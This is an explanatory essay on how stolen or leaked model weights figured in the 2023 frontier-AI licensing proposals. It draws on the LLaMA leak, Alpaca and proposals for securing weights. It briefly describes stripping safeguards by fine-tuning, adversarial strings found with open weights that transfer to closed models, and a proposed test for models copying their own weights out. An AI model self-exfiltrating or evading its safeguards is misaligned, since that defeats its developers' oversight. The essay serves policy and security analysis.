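# Stolen and leaked model weights in the 2023 proposals to license frontier AI

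## Model weights, the 2023 setting and the LLaMA leak

In 2023 lawmakers, AI companies and researchers proposed several schemes to license frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models whose capabilities might threaten public safety. Some centred on a deployment licence, which a developer would need before offering a model widely. Others added a development licence, required before or during training. The choice between them depends partly on security, because a trained model is a file that someone may copy before its developer has asked permission to deploy it. Several proposals therefore treated a stolen or leaked model much like a published one, and would have required developers to secure their models from training onward. Critics replied that restrictions on publishing achieve little if theft is likely, and some thought licensing would itself do harm.

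### What a thief gets

A language model is a large network of simple calculations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers on the network's connections, which set how strongly one part influences the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and the developer then saves them in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for purposes the developer never intended. As chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, Jason Clinton spent almost half his time protecting this file, and he told VentureBeat that an attacker who got all of it would have "the entire neural network".

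LLaMA, a family of four language models from Meta, makes a good worked example because Meta published the figures. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give the largest model 65.2 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common storage format, the file comes to

65.2 billion × 2 bytes = 130.4 billion bytes, or about 130 GB.

The weights of the largest LLaMA model fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. To train it, Meta ran 2,048 A100 chips (processors built for data centres) for about 21 days, using 1,022,362 chip-hours and 449 megawatt-hours of electricity. These figures cover only the final training run. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole family of models over roughly five months used 2,638 megawatt-hours, nearly six times as much.

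Someone with a copy of the weights pays only to run the model, which costs far less than training it. Soon after the LLaMA weights became public, one user reported running the largest model on a single rented A100 for $1.50 an hour. The user had rounded each parameter to fit in one byte, which shrank the file to about 65 GB, small enough for the chip's 80 GB of memory. Meta's final training run took about a million chip-hours, which would have cost about $1.5 million at the same rental price.

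Model weights differ from most trade secrets because the thief gets a finished product, as with pirated software. A rival who steals the drawings of an engine still needs a factory, suppliers and people who know how to build engines. Every copy of the weights is as good as the original, and the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, as RAND, a US policy research organisation, noted in its 2024 report on securing them, and an attacker who takes them can exploit those investments directly. The theft can also harm people other than the owner. Clinton said Anthropic worried less about its intellectual property than about proliferation, the spread of a powerful model to people whom neither the developer nor a regulator can control.

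A complete copy still takes some hardware and skill to use. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the equipment to run the largest LLaMA. Clinton's file was far bigger than LLaMA's, at about a terabyte, and would need more than a dozen 80 GB chips just to hold it. A lack of know-how also slowed early users of LLaMA, but only for several days. They complained of poor output until one of them traced the problem to bad default settings in the code that Meta had supplied for generating text. He changed a few of the settings and the results improved at once.

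### Four ways to hold or reach a model

People can get at a model by four routes, and the routes differ mainly in who ends up with the file.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Can the developer withdraw or update the model? | Can the developer monitor use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access: people use the model through the developer's servers | The developer and any hosting partner | Yes | Yes |
| Open release: the developer publishes the weights | Anyone who downloads them | No. It can publish a newer version, but old copies keep working | No |
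| Leak: someone with authorised access publishes the weights without permission | Anyone who finds a copy | No. It can ask websites to delete copies | No |
| Theft: an outsider or insider takes the weights without permission | The thief, plus anyone the thief sells or gives them to | No | No, and it may not know that the theft happened |

An application programming interface (API) lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. OpenAI relied on this method for its most capable models in 2023. According to VentureBeat, the company shared the weights of these models only with its partner Microsoft. Because every request passed through its own machines, OpenAI could control applications and filter violent or sexual content, as The Decoder noted in its coverage of the LLaMA leak. It could also change the model for all users at once.

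A developer that releases a model openly gives all of this up, even under a restrictive copyright licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts a model as openly released if it is freely available online, whatever conditions the developer attaches. This definition suits a discussion of safety, because conditions of use give the developer grounds to sue but no technical means of stopping anyone. (A copyright licence sets terms between developer and user, and is unrelated to the government licences in the 2023 proposals.) The paper treats both APIs and open release as forms of broad deployment, so a deployment licence could cover either. Leaks and thefts are different because the developer never decides to deploy the model, so a regulator has no application to refuse.

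Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to applicants it had approved, who were bound by its terms. It could turn an applicant down, but once an approved researcher had downloaded the files, Meta relied on that person to follow the terms.

### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered them under a noncommercial licence for research, with access granted case by case to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. Meta said these limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and that it was sharing the models so that researchers without large computing budgets could study how such systems fail. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same day that the company was "committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported.

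On 3 March, a week after Meta released LLaMA with limits on access, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The link was a torrent, which points to a file shared through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another. No central server holds the file, so there is no single machine to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to the official version, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with it and that they matched. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

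Meta had little time to respond. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), started downloading the torrent and looked through the partial files. He found a working link to Meta's own servers, which the leaker had apparently included by accident, and made it public. Meta shut the link off within about two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a hosting service that didn't charge for downloads. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people got the models that way. He had downloaded all four models in 98 minutes and measured them at 235,164,838,073 bytes, which agrees closely with two bytes for each of their 117.4 billion parameters.

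Meta did not deny the leak and kept its release strategy. Its spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The company also sent takedown requests to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In its notice to GitHub, Meta (2023) called the distribution unauthorised and said that most or all of the copies other users had made of Presser's repository also infringed its rights. GitHub's archive lists the notice under 21 March, eighteen days after the torrent appeared. Ten days later, Presser filed a counter-notice denying that the material infringed anyone's copyright (GitHub, 2023).

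Meta's takedown requests could work only against websites with an owner to contact. A survey of 4chan by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, or GNET (2023), found that modified versions of the model kept circulating there after Meta asked for the link's removal, and that some users claimed to have bypassed safeguards against xenophobic content. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both arrangements. He told a reporter for CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

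As far as the public evidence shows, nobody broke into Meta to get the files. Presser took the link inside the torrent to be the personal one that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. He doubted that an employee was responsible, and he expected that Meta could identify the leaker by checking the link against its records. This is one outsider's inference, and Meta would not discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. Meta's phrase about circumventing the approval process would fit either an applicant who got approval dishonestly or one who broke the terms afterwards. Either way, Meta handed over the weights itself and a recipient passed them on in breach of the conditions, so LLaMA was a leak and not a theft. It is therefore poor evidence of how well AI companies guard weights they mean to keep to themselves, though much better evidence of what happens once a copy is out.

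Biderman also told The Verge that companies will find it harder to release anything to researchers if people do not respect good-faith attempts to share technology within legal and ethical limits.

### Alpaca and the cheap derivatives

LLaMA as Meta trained it was a raw text predictor. It continued whatever text it was given and did not reliably follow instructions, so it fell some way short of a usable chatbot. Ten days after the torrent appeared, a Stanford team closed much of that gap cheaply. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, which has about 7 billion parameters, by training it a little further on a narrow set of examples.

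Stanford's Alpaca team began with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They then had one of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on these took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. Those 24 chip-hours were about 1/3,400 of the 82,432 that Meta had used to train LLaMA 7B.

Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small, the judges had built the system, and each task was a single request such as drafting an email. The result supports little more than the claim that the two models were about equally good at short everyday requests. The team also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than OpenAI's model. For example, it got the capital of Tanzania wrong.

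The public demonstration had a content filter and a hidden watermark in its output. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that neither would restrain people who had the weights or who trained their own version. They took the demonstration offline soon afterwards, citing hosting costs and the inadequate filter. By then they had published the recipe, the data and the code. Within weeks Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, released a version called Alpaca-LoRA that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer then selling for $55, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The programmer Simon Willison described the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as "glacially" slow on such a machine.

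Alpaca does not seem to have depended on the leak. Its team accepted Meta's ban on commercial use, thanked the company for releasing LLaMA and asked for its guidance before publishing any weights. But the leak let more people follow Alpaca's method. From 3 March they could download the base model by torrent without Meta's approval, and the remaining steps cost about $600 on Stanford's figures.

### The calendar of 2023

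Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote within days of the leak that discussions of AI policy were drifting towards control of models and the computers that train them. Events during the rest of the year supported his view. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI oversight. In June the subcommittee's two leading members, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta about LLaMA (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July, when leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House and Meta openly released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for AI legislation in September, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October.

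## The case for treating theft and leaks like open release

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues argued that the possibility of theft is a reason to license the development of frontier models as well as their deployment. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They stated on the first page that authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim, by the author or the author's employer. Their argument about theft is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI, or any single author, believed.

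### The proliferation problem

Anderljung and colleagues see three difficulties for a regulator: a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, the safeguards on a deployed model may fail, and the model or its abilities may spread to other people, which they call the proliferation problem. Training the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, so many more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build it. Anyone who obtained a copy could pass it on.

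Anderljung and colleagues name three routes by which frontier models can spread: open-sourcing (by which they mean open release), reproduction and theft. Reproduction means that another developer builds a model that performs at least as well without having the original's weights. According to Anderljung and colleagues, developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one or two years, even when the original was available only through an API. Many leading models used simple techniques and freely available data, so the technical barriers were often low.

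The 2023 licensing proposals offered no example of a stolen AI model, but cited the long record of states and lone criminals breaking in to steal digital assets of comparable value. They acknowledged that many AI developers already took significant measures to protect their models, but predicted that attacks would become more sophisticated as models grew more strategically useful and harder to build.

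Theft, leaks and open release could each bring dangerous capabilities to people a regulator cannot reach, such as criminals and hostile governments. A regulator can fine a domestic company or bar it from the market, but it cannot do either to a foreign intelligence service. To prevent harm from these people, the law has to act on the developer before the model gets out.

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users often find new abilities after release by changing their prompts or connecting the model to other software. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that people may not learn how important it was to contain a model until someone has already open-sourced, reproduced or stolen it. A developer therefore can't safely wait for a worrying test result before guarding the weights.

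To show how quickly capabilities spread, they listed five cases. They did not sort them by route, but their descriptions make that possible.

| Original model | What followed | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia; images of faces) | Nvidia published the model in February 2019, and fake social media accounts used its faces later that year | Immediate | Open release |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind; protein structures) | A group of researchers built and published OpenFold, which was similarly capable | About 2 years | Reproduction |
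| GPT-3 (OpenAI; text) | DeepMind built Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months | Reproduction |
| LLaMA (Meta; text) | Users posted the weights on several websites | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI; text) | Stanford researchers built Alpaca in an attempt to recreate it | About 3 months | Reproduction |

These five cases show that capabilities can spread within days or months, but they are weak evidence about theft because none of them involved it. The times are also counted from the original's announcement or release, so the list has no example of a model that was stolen or leaked before its developer had shown it to anyone, which is the situation that matters most for the licensing argument.

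The cases also differ in who ended up with the capability. Gopher stayed with DeepMind, a large company that any regulator could find, and DeepMind announced the model a year after apparently finishing it. Alpaca spread more widely, but Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that its method seems to fall short of the larger model's abilities. Only the StyleGAN entry describes any misuse. Anderljung and colleagues also caution that the cases are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or beneficial.

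### From theft before deployment to a development licence

To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that its model met certain safety standards, much as a drug company must for a new drug. This protects the public only from models whose developers apply, not from stolen models that thieves use without a licence. Anderljung and colleagues note that "theft is feasible before deployment".

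Training a frontier model can take several months, and companies commonly save copies partway through, called checkpoints, to track progress. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring safety assessments of these unfinished models, partly to stop dangerous abilities from spreading before anyone has noticed them. Someone could also steal a checkpoint, so the risk of theft begins during training, well before launch, and continues through months of testing.

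The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some future models may be dangerous enough to justify licensing.
2. Such a model could do serious harm in the hands of anyone who held a copy, whether or not its developer had deployed it.
3. A thief or leaker could get a copy out before deployment.
4. A deployment licence takes effect only when the developer wants to deploy, so it does nothing about such a copy.
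5. A development licence could close this gap by requiring the developer to protect the model from theft while building it.

Anderljung and colleagues conclude cautiously that licensing deployment alone "may be inadequate" and that development licences "may be a useful complement". They also give reasons for licensing development that do not depend on theft. Companies use new models internally and test them on paid workers before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might never deploy a model widely, and might instead use it to produce inventions that it sells in some other form. Overseeing development would also help the regulator keep up with the technology. But these reasons would not justify a legal duty to guard the weights, because the argument for that duty depends on theft or leaks.

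"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" advises that if tests find a severe risk that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence, the developer should not deploy the model, should secure it against theft, and should consider deleting it. A regulator that could only refuse deployment could stop the launch of such a model, but the company could then leave the file on a poorly protected server without breaking any rule.

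Anderljung and colleagues admit that approval at the development stage is less common than approval for sale, but offer two American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them and must fly them under restrictions. The closer comparison is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain highly dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who possess, use or transfer these agents must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. They must also undergo security assessments meant to keep the agents away from people who might misuse them.

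The pathogen programme fits the argument because its duties begin as soon as a laboratory possesses a listed pathogen. A laboratory that studies the pathogen and never sells anything must still keep it secure, because it would be dangerous if it got out. The same reasoning would apply to a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it on its own servers.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to deciding what to guard. Biologists know which pathogens to list because they have studied them, but a developer would have to protect a model during training, before anyone knows whether it will be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues respond by covering models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, and they suggest using the amount of computing used in training as a first way to identify them. One figure they mention is 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than anyone had used for a single model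 by then. They concede that their definition is not precise enough for regulation. They also note that someone could get around a computing threshold by taking an openly released model just below it and training it further until it exceeded the threshold. Someone could do the same with a stolen model.

They also consider licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. In their view, the models deployed in 2023 did not yet appear to pose such severe risks, and licensing them could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They use LLaMA as an example of how fast weights can spread and do not suggest that Meta should have needed a licence for it. The proposal also depends partly on frontier models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could make one, they write,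 it might be better to regulate how people use such models and to strengthen defences against them.

The argument's claim about theft is therefore fairly modest. Anderljung and colleagues list theft with open-sourcing and reproduction as ways a capability can escape control, and they conclude that regulation should begin before deployment. They never say that the three routes are equally likely or reach equally many people. Their descriptions suggest otherwise, since an open release reaches everyone online, while the thieves they worry about most are well-resourced adversaries. Even so, their conclusion requires only that theft before deployment be likely and harmful enough to justify a second licence, though they don't estimate the likelihood or the harm.

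Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, similarly wanted a licensing regime under which the government could stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as also wanting "certain guarantees of security before they are deployed". He thus put open sharing and poor security under one set of rules, although the guarantees he asked for would come at deployment.

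Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, proposed that the leading AI companies set up teams to check their risk management and report to the board. A later revision of the paper lists the theft of weights, possibly before release, as one of four ways models can proliferate. Schuett co-wrote the July paper with 23 others and cites it on this point, so his agreement adds little independent support.

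The idea reappears in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on US certification of aircraft designs. A company would need government authorisation before training any model above a computing threshold, and the regulator would first verify the company's security and safety measures. The proposal sets the requirement this early because a model could be stolen, or the company might use an unapproved model internally.

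### The senators' letter to Meta

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley reached a similar position by starting from an actual leak. In June 2023 they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law about the spread of LLaMA. They put "leak" in quotation marks in their first sentence, and later observed that Meta called the event a leak while its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Hawley's office told the press in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023) that Meta had "only purported" to limit the model to approved researchers.

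The senators argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak, though they did not accuse it of arranging one. They wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably", that its protections seemed minimal, and that Meta "should have known" it would spread widely. From this they argued that Meta had a duty to assess the risks beforehand. They said it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment, despite the realistic prospect of broad distribution, "even if unauthorized".

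The senators held Meta responsible for what recipients of LLaMA might do in breach of Meta's terms. Usually, the recipient who breaks the terms is blamed for a leak, and the company is seen as the injured party. By the senators' reasoning, a developer that gives files to people it cannot control would have to answer for where the files were likely to go, much as if it had published them. The senators wrote that Meta chose to distribute LLaMA in an "unrestrained and permissive manner", although Meta had required an application and an agreement.

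They asked Meta what assessment it had made of the likelihood and consequences of LLaMA reaching unauthorised recipients. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used to keep the model from becoming public. Other questions were whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines, and whether it had a policy on when a model should not be public at all.

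The number of approved researchers bears directly on whether the leak was foreseeable. Suppose that each recipient has an independent 1% chance of passing the files on. With *n* recipients, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% with 100 recipients and above 99% with 500. The 1% is only an illustration, but it shows that a company could trust every individual applicant and still have good reason to expect a leak. This supports the senators better than the leak itself does, since almost anything looks predictable afterwards. They cited no earlier leak of a comparable model, and Vice had described the LLaMA leak as the first from a major technology firm.

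The letter is limited as evidence and has no legal force. The senators were asking for information, and they inferred that Meta had not done an assessment from how little it had published about one. They also saw a good case for openness, writing that access to a full model allows research that closed systems do not easily permit, and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could stifle competition. But they judged that, at this stage of the technology, a developer could respond to abuse more effectively if it kept control of the model.

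The senators' reasoning applies less directly to theft. Meta could have given its model to fewer recipients, or none, but a company whose model is stolen has no such choice. The natural question is then whether the company took reasonable precautions against a foreseeable break-in. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that under US law, a person can be negligent for failing to guard against foreseeable crimes by someone else. The paper was discussing developers who publish their models deliberately, and it said lawyers still had to clarify how the principle applied even to them.

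Seger and colleagues also explain why liability may not be enough. When harm comes through a malicious user, it can be hard to trace it to its source or to show that the developer caused it. Courts cannot enforce liability rules before a developer deploys a model. Seger and colleagues therefore see regulation, such as licensing, as the only way to compel safety measures before an open release, with liability as a complement. The same reasoning applies to security, because a lawsuit after a theft cannot bring the weights back.

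### Why a copy cannot be recalled

In September 2023, Seger and colleagues published a paper whose main claim is that some highly capable models of the near future may be too dangerous to open-source, at least initially. Most of their reasons concern what someone can do with a copy of the weights, so they hold even if the copy was stolen or leaked, though theft is not the paper's main concern.

The case for treating theft and leaks like open release starts from the fact that open release cannot be undone. Publishing a corrected version afterwards may not help. Users generally want updates to ordinary software because the updates protect them. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so the people who most want to misuse that ability have the most reason to keep the old version.

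Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters in the code that runs the model. Anyone could switch off the filter on Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, by deleting one line of that code. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and a holder can train the refusals away. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the data its customers use, but nobody inspects fine-tuning on a private machine. Seger and colleagues add that giving a model new dangerous abilities is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data, computing power and roughly the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning.

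Having one model's weights can help an attacker against other models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. A thief who had the weights behind a live commercial service would presumably find it even easier to attack that service.

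Running a stolen or leaked copy is cheap, as it was with LLaMA. Seger and colleagues estimate that someone could rent the hardware to run the largest Llama 2 model for about $4 an hour. Running a model for millions of users is expensive, but an attacker may need only a few answers. Their example is someone looking for a single critical weakness in a piece of infrastructure.

Seger and colleagues come close to saying outright that a leak has the same result as open release. They write in a footnote that when a developer publishes a model's code but withholds the weights, and those weights leak, the public in effect has a ready-trained open-source model. They expect such leaks to be frequent because the files are usually smaller than 256 GB and people can share them easily and without trace. The ease of sharing is well supported, but the only leak they cite is LLaMA's, which is thin evidence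 for how often leaks will happen. They also warn that letting selected outside researchers download a model risks a leak, so they advise developers to vet recipients carefully and, where the research allows it, to use special APIs instead.

Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and Jonas Schuett co-wrote both this paper and the July one, and both papers carry the same disclaimer about endorsement. The papers' agreement is best read as one developing position within a small research community.

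The strongest argument for treating theft and leaks like open release is that the developer loses control of the model in all three cases. Once someone outside the developer's control has a complete copy of the weights, the developer cannot recall it, correct it or see how anyone uses it, and the holder can remove the safeguards at any time. This loss of control is permanent unless the holder gives up every copy. That is a good reason to protect a dangerous model before anyone has decided whether to deploy it.

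The claim leaves open who gets the copy. An open release gives the model to criminals and hostile governments, but also to researchers and security teams who might find its flaws or build defences against it. A leak on a public website reaches much the same people. If an intelligence service steals a model and tells nobody, the developer loses control of that copy just as completely, but the criminals whom Anderljung and colleagues also worry about are no closer to getting it.

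## The security conditions demanded in 2023

If a model can be stolen before its developer deploys it, security rules have to specify how well the developer must guard the weights and from what date. Politicians, companies and researchers made about a dozen proposals on this in 2023. Nearly all called for developers of frontier models to protect the weights, but only a few would have made protection a condition of a licence, and hardly any specified how strong it had to be.

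### What the licensing proposals required

Anderljung and colleagues tied security to licensing most directly, proposing that their development licence could require protection against theft. The developer would also keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run, and the government could help smaller companies with the cost. Later standards would set the required level of security. The regulator would itself become worth attacking, because companies would send it sensitive details about their models. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised regulators to collect only the information they clearly needed and to share it with few people.

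Jason Matheny of RAND wanted "guarantees of security" before deployment, but by then the weights might have been on the company's servers for months. He also spoke of guardrails around models "that are being built", so he may have wanted a duty that applied earlier too. America's competitors were among those he wanted to keep powerful models from.

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a blueprint published in May 2023, put most of the security burden on data centres. It supported a new regulator that would license the development or deployment of "highly capable" models. The conditions it suggested for developers were advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by internal and external experts, and checkpoints along the way. It dealt with protection from attackers through a separate licence for operators of the data centres where developers trained, tested and ran these models.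 Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards to get the licence, and would then share threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator. A developer could run its own data centre if that met the same standards.

This arrangement makes practical sense because frontier models need large data centres, which are few and hard to hide, whereas Microsoft described moving the weights, the "crown jewels", from country to country as "currently trivial". But an operator controls only the building and the machines, while the developer decides which of its employees may open the files. An attacker who bribes one of those employees or steals a password may not need to break into the data centre. Microsoft also had a stake in the outcome, since it had built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4 and so would have been among the first applicants for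 a licence.

When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented these ideas in public, he described a licence that would apply "before such a model is deployed", according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*. The agency would be told about the developer's tests and would check its safety protocols. The full blueprint also covered training and theft, which a listener could easily have missed.

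Nine days before Microsoft published its blueprint, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away" (PBS, 2023). At the same hearing, he also described the idea more loosely as a combination of "licensing or registration" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). With registration alone, the government would know that a model existed but could not refuse permission for it.

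When a senator asked Altman for a plan, he listed a licensing agency, safety standards with tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. He did not list protection against the theft of weights, but one of his suggested tests concerned whether a model could copy its own weights to computers outside the developer's control. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he wanted safeguards to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild".

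In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described protecting model weights as something OpenAI already did. He said the company offered its most powerful models as services partly to protect its intellectual property. It also had controls to prevent and detect the copying of models by insiders, hired outsiders to try to break in, and worked with cloud providers to protect its models in the data centre, according to Altman. These were OpenAI's own practices, which it could change at any time.

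Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came closer to the argument for a development licence. Their *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, written in a personal capacity, answered a White House request for public advice on AI policy. They wanted a federal body to license the deployment of frontier models, and ideally their development too, since a finished model might spread through theft or an internal leak. A developer would need the development licence before any training run above a set amount of computing. Fist also co-wrote the forthcoming paper by Anderljung and colleagues that the response cites, so the response isn't independent support for them.

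Fist and his co-authors were unusual in naming specific standards. They wrote that frontier developers should at least follow the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both are general standards that an insurance company might use. They help an organisation find and manage its risks, but following them does not show that it could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a particular file. Fist and his co-authors also recommended that outside evaluators who needed a model should work on the developer's premises, so that nobody had to send the weights over the internet.

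They are less clear about how they would enforce any of this. Although theft was one of their reasons for licensing development, their examples of what a developer must show to get a licence are risk assessments and external evaluations, and do not include security. They mention cybersecurity elsewhere, as a minimum standard for data centres able to train frontier models and as one of the practices the government should demand from companies that want its contracts.

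Senators Blumenthal and Hawley left an even wider gap in the legislative framework they published in September, which does not list weight security among its conditions for a licence. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds an unofficial copy, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents.

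Only the framework's national security section deals with where models end up. In it, the senators called for export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly abuse human rights. An export control bars a company from selling or sending a model to certain customers, but it doesn't by itself specify how well the company must protect the model's weights from theft.

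The two senators did not list preventing leaks among the duties of a licensed developer, even though they had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak only three months earlier. The omission may mean little, because they were writing an outline and an oversight body could read "risk management" to include theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports that the outline would form the basis of a bill, which might have filled in the details.

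### Amodei's supply chain and Anthropic's two-party control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put security first among his recommendations when he appeared before the same subcommittee in July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a supply chain that runs from chip-making machines to chips to trained models on the servers of companies like Anthropic. The United States already restricted exports of the machines and chips, but Amodei argued that a rival could do without both by taking the finished model, which was open to "export" through "cybertheft or uncontrolled release".

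Amodei concluded that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" in storing their models. This duty would cover any model on a server, including one the company never meant to deploy, which matters because such a model can also be stolen. He also proposed mandatory safety tests during development and before release, and suggested NIST as the agency to oversee them. He didn't ask for a licence by name, but a rule that nobody may release a model until it passes would work much like a deployment licence.

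It is unclear whether "uncontrolled release" was meant to include deliberate open release as well as leaks. Amodei did warn the senators that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if these became powerful enough. Years later, Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* that he denied that Anthropic supported a ban on open-weight models.

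Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published the day Amodei testified, calls for model weights and the research behind them to have protection "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its central recommendation is two-party control, under which nobody can access the most sensitive systems alone.

Suppose an engineer named Ana needs to open a saved copy of a model to find out why a training run crashed. Under two-party control, she has to request access and give her reason, whereas an ordinary company might give her permanent access to the folder. Her colleague Ben checks the request and approves access for two hours. A hacker who steals Ana's password can't open the copy unless Ben also approves the request. If Ana takes a bribe, she has to recruit Ben or fool him. Anthropic compares the method to a vault that two people must open with two different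 keys.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much this might help. Say that 100 employees work with the weights, and that each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of falling under an attacker's control in a given year. If any one of them can copy the file, the chance that the attacker has a way in is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If the attacker needs two of them, one to ask and one to approve, the chance is

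1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.5%.

The numbers are invented, but the reduction of about twentyfold explains why Anthropic thought the control necessary. That reduction depends on Ben actually reading the requests. It also depends on the software that enforces the rule, because an intruder who finds a flaw in it can bypass both employees. Anthropic acknowledged that two-party control works only on top of good general security. The method would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, since Meta deliberately sent the weights to outside researchers.

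Anthropic wanted two-party control applied to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Large technology companies already used it against their most advanced attackers, and Anthropic thought small AI companies could manage it too. Its other main recommendation was to extend two sets of practices for writing secure software, a NIST framework and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, to the building of models. Together, they give each deployed model a record of custody going back to the company that made it. This record helps the company notice tampering and lets customers check where a model came from. It does less to stop theft, because a thief has no reason to keep the record.

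Anthropic was more cautious than Amodei, its chief executive, about making security measures compulsory. Amodei told the senators that companies should have to meet stringent standards, while Anthropic wrote that many measures could begin as voluntary arrangements and that "in time it may be appropriate" to make them compulsory. As a step between the two, it suggested using government purchasing. In 2021 President Biden had ordered officials to set security requirements for software the government bought, and according to Anthropic the industry spent heavily to meet them and keep its federal contracts. The same approach could reach AI developers quickly, since many of them rented computers from cloud companies that sold to the government.

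Government purchasing requirements would probably have raised security standards faster than a new statute, but companies could avoid them by declining the contracts. The requirements would not apply to a developer with its own data centres and no government customers, however dangerous its model. Good security at a cloud company also does not control what a developer's own staff do with the weights. Anthropic was still putting its own recommendations into practice when it published them.

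### Promises, reports and advice

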